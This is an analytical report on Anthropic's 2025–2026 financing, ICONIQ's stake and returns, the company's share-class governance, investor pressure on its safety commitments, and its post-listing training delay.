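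### What Anthropic bought afterwards

Compute is the easiest of the three uses to trace. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and access to SpaceX's Colossus data centres. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Dina (2026) recounts in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that in late September 2026 Reuters saw a prospectus with $518 billion of compute commitments, most of which Anthropic could not cancel. The November amendment to the S-1 gives a broader total of $895.4 billion, which includes leases and deals signed after September. Anthropic expects about half of that to fall due before 2031 and nearly all of the rest by 2045.

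The $13 billion Series F comes to less than 1.5% of the total commitments. It would have covered about a year and a half of compute at the rate Anthropic was spending when the round closed, and four months at the rate a year later.

Amodei told Fortune in December 2025 that he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data centre, because revenue brings in money while a data centre costs money. Anthropic has since needed a great deal of data centre capacity as well as revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5 billion on compute rented at short notice, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, and made an operating loss of $567 million. Having the cash to book capacity early can therefore save a lot of money, which is a good argument for raising more than the company needed at the time.

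There is also public evidence of the international expansion, but not of its cost. In late September 2025 Anthropic said it would triple its workforce outside the United States that year, and it opened a Tokyo office in October. It later agreed a partnership with the Indian firm Tata Consultancy Services, which will give Claude to 50,000 of its employees across 56 countries. Anthropic probably drew up the hiring plan before the round, because it announced the plan so soon afterwards. Offices and salespeople also cost much less than chips.

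Safety research is the hardest use of the money to trace, and for many people outside the company it matters most. Sacra's long summary of the S-1 gives figures for compute and for the cost of matching donations, but none for safety. Even a company willing to publish a figure would struggle to separate safety spending from the rest. Anthropic credits its alignment and interpretability research with making its models more reliable, so the same experiment can serve both safety and sales. Safety researchers also use the same chips as the rest of the company, and the revenue lost by delaying a model to test it doesn't appear in any research budget.

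Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the S-1 because it wants to sound like a normal company to investors. He may be right, but without a figure for spending on safety research, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether that research grew as fast as the rest of the company after September 2025, or whether it received any of the new money.

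### Why nobody can trace the $13 billion

Anthropic pooled the Series F money with money from earlier investors, loans and customers, and paid all its bills from that pool.

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. It had raised at least as much as the $10 billion it spent before the Series F, so whether it had used any of the Series F money is a matter of bookkeeping. It had used none of the $13 billion if the oldest money is counted as spent first, and most of it if the Series F is counted first.

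The main effect of the Series F was probably to let Anthropic commit to more compute sooner, whatever the money itself was spent on. Without the round, Anthropic would almost certainly have kept its safety researchers and opened some offices abroad, since both were central to its plans and cost little relative to compute. But it would have found it much harder to promise suppliers billions of dollars for chips while its sales covered only two-thirds of its computing costs.

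## What ICONIQ gained in ownership, influence and return

ICONIQ kept buying Anthropic shares after the Series F. By October 2026 it had invested more than $6 billion, its largest deal ever, and its stake was worth about $17 billion. Bloomberg reported these figures on 22 October, and 金融界 relayed them, citing people familiar with the matter. ICONIQ declined to comment.

The $17 billion assumes the $965 billion valuation from May 2026, so ICONIQ owned about 1.8% of Anthropic, a large share for a venture investor. Sequoia, a much better-known venture firm, had paid $3 billion for about 1%, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC had paid more than $4.5 billion for a similar share. All three stakes were small next to those of Amazon and Google, which were together worth about $316 billion after the listing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s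 $81 billion IPO*.

The $6 billion covers several rounds. ICONIQ also co-led the $30 billion Series G in February 2026, according to KSL, and Forge lists it among the key investors in the Series H that May. Neither company has published what ICONIQ paid in the Series F.

### Why the share price rose less than the valuation

Anthropic's valuation grew 5.3-fold between the Series F and May 2026, from $183 billion to $965 billion. The main share price grew only 4.2-fold, from $140.97 to $589.01.

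Dilution explains the gap. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 1.30 billion shares in September 2025 and 1.64 billion in May 2026, an increase of 26%. An investor who put $1 billion into the Series F at the main price would have owned 0.55% of the company at first and 0.43% by May, when the stake was worth $4.2 billion. Had the stake stayed at 0.55%, it would have been worth $5.3 billion.

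Much of this dilution was harmless because Anthropic sold the new shares at full price. But in May it also issued many shares for far less. Forge lists 163 million shares at $20.93 or $50.48, and 101 million at the full price of $589.01. Buyers paid $5.5 billion for the cheaper shares, which would have been worth about $96 billion at full price. The Series F investors may have expected some of this, because Anthropic had apparently promised at least the $20.93 shares years earlier.

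### What ICONIQ probably paid in the Series F

ICONIQ's stake was worth $17 billion in May, about 2.8 times the $6 billion it had paid. If ICONIQ had spent all $6 billion in the Series F, the stake would have been worth about $25 billion, so it must have bought much of the stake later at higher prices.

The same numbers give a rough range for ICONIQ's Series F payment. By May, a dollar invested in the Series F was worth $4.18, a dollar in the Series G was worth $2.27, and a dollar in the Series H was still worth $1. Let *x* be the Series F payment in billions. If the rest of the $6 billion went into the Series G, then 4.18*x* + 2.27(6 − *x*) = 17, and *x* is about 1.8. If the rest went into the Series H, then 4.18*x* + (6 − *x*) = 17, and *x* is about 3.5.

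ICONIQ therefore probably put between $1.8 billion and $3.5 billion into the Series F, or 14% to 27% of the round. The figure may be near the lower end, since ICONIQ co-led the Series G and presumably invested heavily in that round. The estimate assumes that ICONIQ paid the main price each time and bought nothing from employees or other shareholders. If ICONIQ's total was rounded up from $6.5 billion, the lower end falls to $1.2 billion. Still, ICONIQ seems to have committed more than the $1 billion that Bloomberg's sources expected in August 2025.

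### The November 2026 listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the price was above the range Anthropic had proposed and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

A price of $83 a share is a gain on the $140.97 that ICONIQ paid, because Anthropic had split its stock ten for one on 17 September, as 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026) reports. An investor with one old share now had ten, each worth a tenth as much, so the Series F price became about $14.10.

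| Round | Main price, adjusted for the split | Value of $1 invested, May 2026 | Value of $1 invested, at $83 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Series F, September 2025 | $14.10 | $4.18 | $5.89 |
| Series G, February 2026 | $25.91 | $2.27 | $3.20 |
| Series H, May 2026 | $58.90 | $1.00 | $1.41 |

A stake worth $17 billion in May comes to about 290 million shares after the split. At $83 a share, the stake was worth $24 billion, four times what ICONIQ had invested. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, puts it at more than $26 billion, or about $90 a share, which is close to the prices at which the stock traded in its first two days. On these figures, ICONIQ had gained $18 billion to $20 billion in less than fifteen months.

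Earlier investors earned far more for each dollar they put in. Spark Capital invested $75 million in 2023, and its stake was worth $7 billion at the May valuation, more than 90 times as much. Menlo Ventures had invested a little over $1 billion and held about $25 billion of stock at the listing price, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). ICONIQ invested roughly six times as much as Menlo for a stake of about the same size. It avoided the years when Anthropic had almost no revenue and might have failed, but accepted a lower multiple in return. Its gain in dollars was still larger than Spark's.

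### Paper value and cash

Nearly all of this gain was unrealized. Anthropic's existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million shares in the offering. Each of the seven founders sold about 3.38 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. Those sales account for the whole amount, so ICONIQ sold nothing in the offering itself.

The stake's paper value can also change quickly. Anthropic's shares closed at about $97 on their first day of trading and $88.91 on their second, during a wider fall in technology stocks. ICONIQ's stake lost about $2.4 billion in value that second day.

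Selling ICONIQ's holding would take time, because a quick sale would probably push the price down. The holding is about a quarter the size of the offering, in which Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares, including the extra shares the banks bought under their option (Anthropic, 2026). Other holders may want to sell too. Thoelcke (2026) warned buyers in *What You'll Actually Own If You Buy Into the Anthropic IPO* about a date when many more shares could reach the market. The venture firms did not seem to be in a hurry to sell, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*.

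Most of the profit will go to the limited partners in ICONIQ's funds. A venture firm typically keeps about a fifth of the profit, plus annual fees. ICONIQ has not published its terms for the Anthropic investment, but at the typical rate it would keep about $3.6 billion of an $18 billion gain.

### What ICONIQ could vote on before the listing

ICONIQ gained little formal power from its investment. Spark was the only venture firm known to have a seat on Anthropic's board, which its partner Yasmin Razavi took after Spark led the Series C in 2023.

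*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, is the best short guide to the old rules. The board had seven seats. Common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of voting preferred stock elected Razavi. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could elect the other four directors, though one of those seats was vacant in October 2026. If the board tied, the chief executive had the deciding vote.

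The most ICONIQ could do with its votes was help the other preferred shareholders choose one of seven directors. If that director did not approve certain new share issues, such as a new employee option plan, protections against dilution took effect. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, some decisions needed approval from either her or 61% of the board. A private agreement listed those decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how much they mattered. Anthropic also has an unpublished investors' rights agreement, which loops thinks probably gives the director further powers.

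The certificate gave preferred shareholders no power to override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of stock. Loops presumes that the trust agreement also lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust, but Anthropic has not published that agreement. Even if such a provision exists, ICONIQ could not have used it without the support of many other shareholders.

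### Who has controlled Anthropic since

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to give the seven founders a combined 50.1% of the votes, an arrangement modelled on the software company Palantir's, according to The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Enough shareholders agreed for Anthropic to put the plan into its S-1. Neither Anthropic nor ICONIQ has announced how ICONIQ voted.

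Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic now has five classes of common stock and offered only one of them to the public. Anthropic describes the classes on the cover of the S-1.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Buyers in the listing and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share |
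| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few limited matters |

Class F, T and E shares carry no right to Anthropic's profits. The founders have enough votes to elect the directors whom the trust does not choose, even if every other shareholder opposes them.

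Preferred stock normally converts to common stock when a company lists. ICONIQ would then have lost its right to be repaid first and its part in choosing a preferred director. In exchange it could sell its shares on the open market. If it holds Class A stock, it has roughly 1% of the general votes and no say over the trust's directors.

The trust's power is also limited, but not in ways that benefit outside investors. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employees' shares act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over once they leave.

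### Do large investors weaken safety commitments?

As with the Gulf funds, investors can have influence without votes. Anthropic can pay for the computing power it has ordered only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep supporting it. Shareholders who bought at a price that assumed fast growth will lose money if Anthropic turns away customers or falls behind its rivals for safety's sake. Anthropic's managers know this and may choose the less cautious option without investors asking them to.

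Mowshowitz sees signs of this in the S-1, where he thinks Anthropic plays down the danger from AI and its own willingness to make sacrifices. As he reads it, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Many safety researchers consider this process one of the most likely ways for humans to lose control of AI.

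Some also doubt that the trust would resist such pressure. Its trustees choose their own successors, and outsiders cannot read the agreement that governs it. By October the trust had placed three directors on the board: Netflix's cofounder Reed Hastings, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. All three have run large organisations, but none is known primarily for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

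Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation and the votes of its founders and the trust protect it against a hostile shareholder. Neither ICONIQ nor all the venture firms together can fire Dario Amodei or replace the board. These protections are weaker against investors' wish for growth, because the founders share it. Quiroz-Gutierrez values the founders' combined holdings at about $142 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which weakens the personal motive, but the pledges are not legally binding, and a founder who plans to give the money away may still want more of it to give.

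Ownership is also widely spread among more than 400 venture investors. No venture firm owns more than 5% of Anthropic, so it is hard for any one of them to threaten the company. But hundreds of investors who all want growth can push the company toward it much as one large investor could, even without coordinating. Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power, have far more leverage than ICONIQ, whether or not they have votes.

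### ICONIQ and the Pentagon dispute

The closest public link between ICONIQ and a decision about safety dates from March 2026. The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to lift its bans on its use for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance in the United States. The department then declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which threatened Anthropic's sales to every company with a defence contract.

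ICONIQ and Lightspeed contacted Anthropic's executives during its dispute with the Pentagon, according to two sources in Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). One source said the two firms were also discussing possible solutions with other investors. The investors' talks with the company focused on preventing a ban on Claude at all Pentagon contractors, and investors repeated their support for Anthropic and said they wanted a settlement. Some were frustrated with Amodei, and one person called the dispute "an ego and diplomacy problem". Others thought he could not give in without alienating employees and the customers who had come to Claude because of his stand.

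Reuters did not attribute any of these opinions to ICONIQ or report that the firm asked Anthropic to drop either ban. ICONIQ may have wanted Anthropic to compromise on them, or only to be more tactful.

Investors disagreed about Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon. Mathews (2026) spoke to six of them for *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. One said he disagreed with Anthropic's position, while another thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost the company money. *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the biggest backers mostly kept quiet in public. Their silence neither helped Anthropic against the government nor put public pressure on the company to give in.

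Anthropic was still refusing to lift the bans when these reports appeared, which is some evidence against the idea that investors control its safety policy. The test could have been harder, since the Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of annual revenue, and the dispute brought Anthropic many new users. The larger risk was that other customers would leave, and investors could not yet tell how many would.

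No public evidence shows that ICONIQ caused Anthropic to weaken, keep or strengthen any safety measure. This is only modestly reassuring, since an investor who wanted to change a company's policy would normally do so in private.

### The training delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In the essay announcing the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he also paused the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve.

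A company that cared only about its share price would probably not have done this so soon after listing. The decision also went further than Mowshowitz had expected a month earlier, when he read the S-1 as a sign that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

However, the cost may be small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Forecasters at his organisation, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

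The timing also makes the delay weaker evidence about investors. Anthropic had just received $91.6 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares to technology companies, so it had unusually little need for investors' approval. An earlier pause is better evidence, because it came before the offering, when Anthropic still had to persuade investors to buy. Anthropic disclosed in the S-1 that it had paused training of its next-generation model for more than a month over security concerns, according to a news summary on Forge's page.
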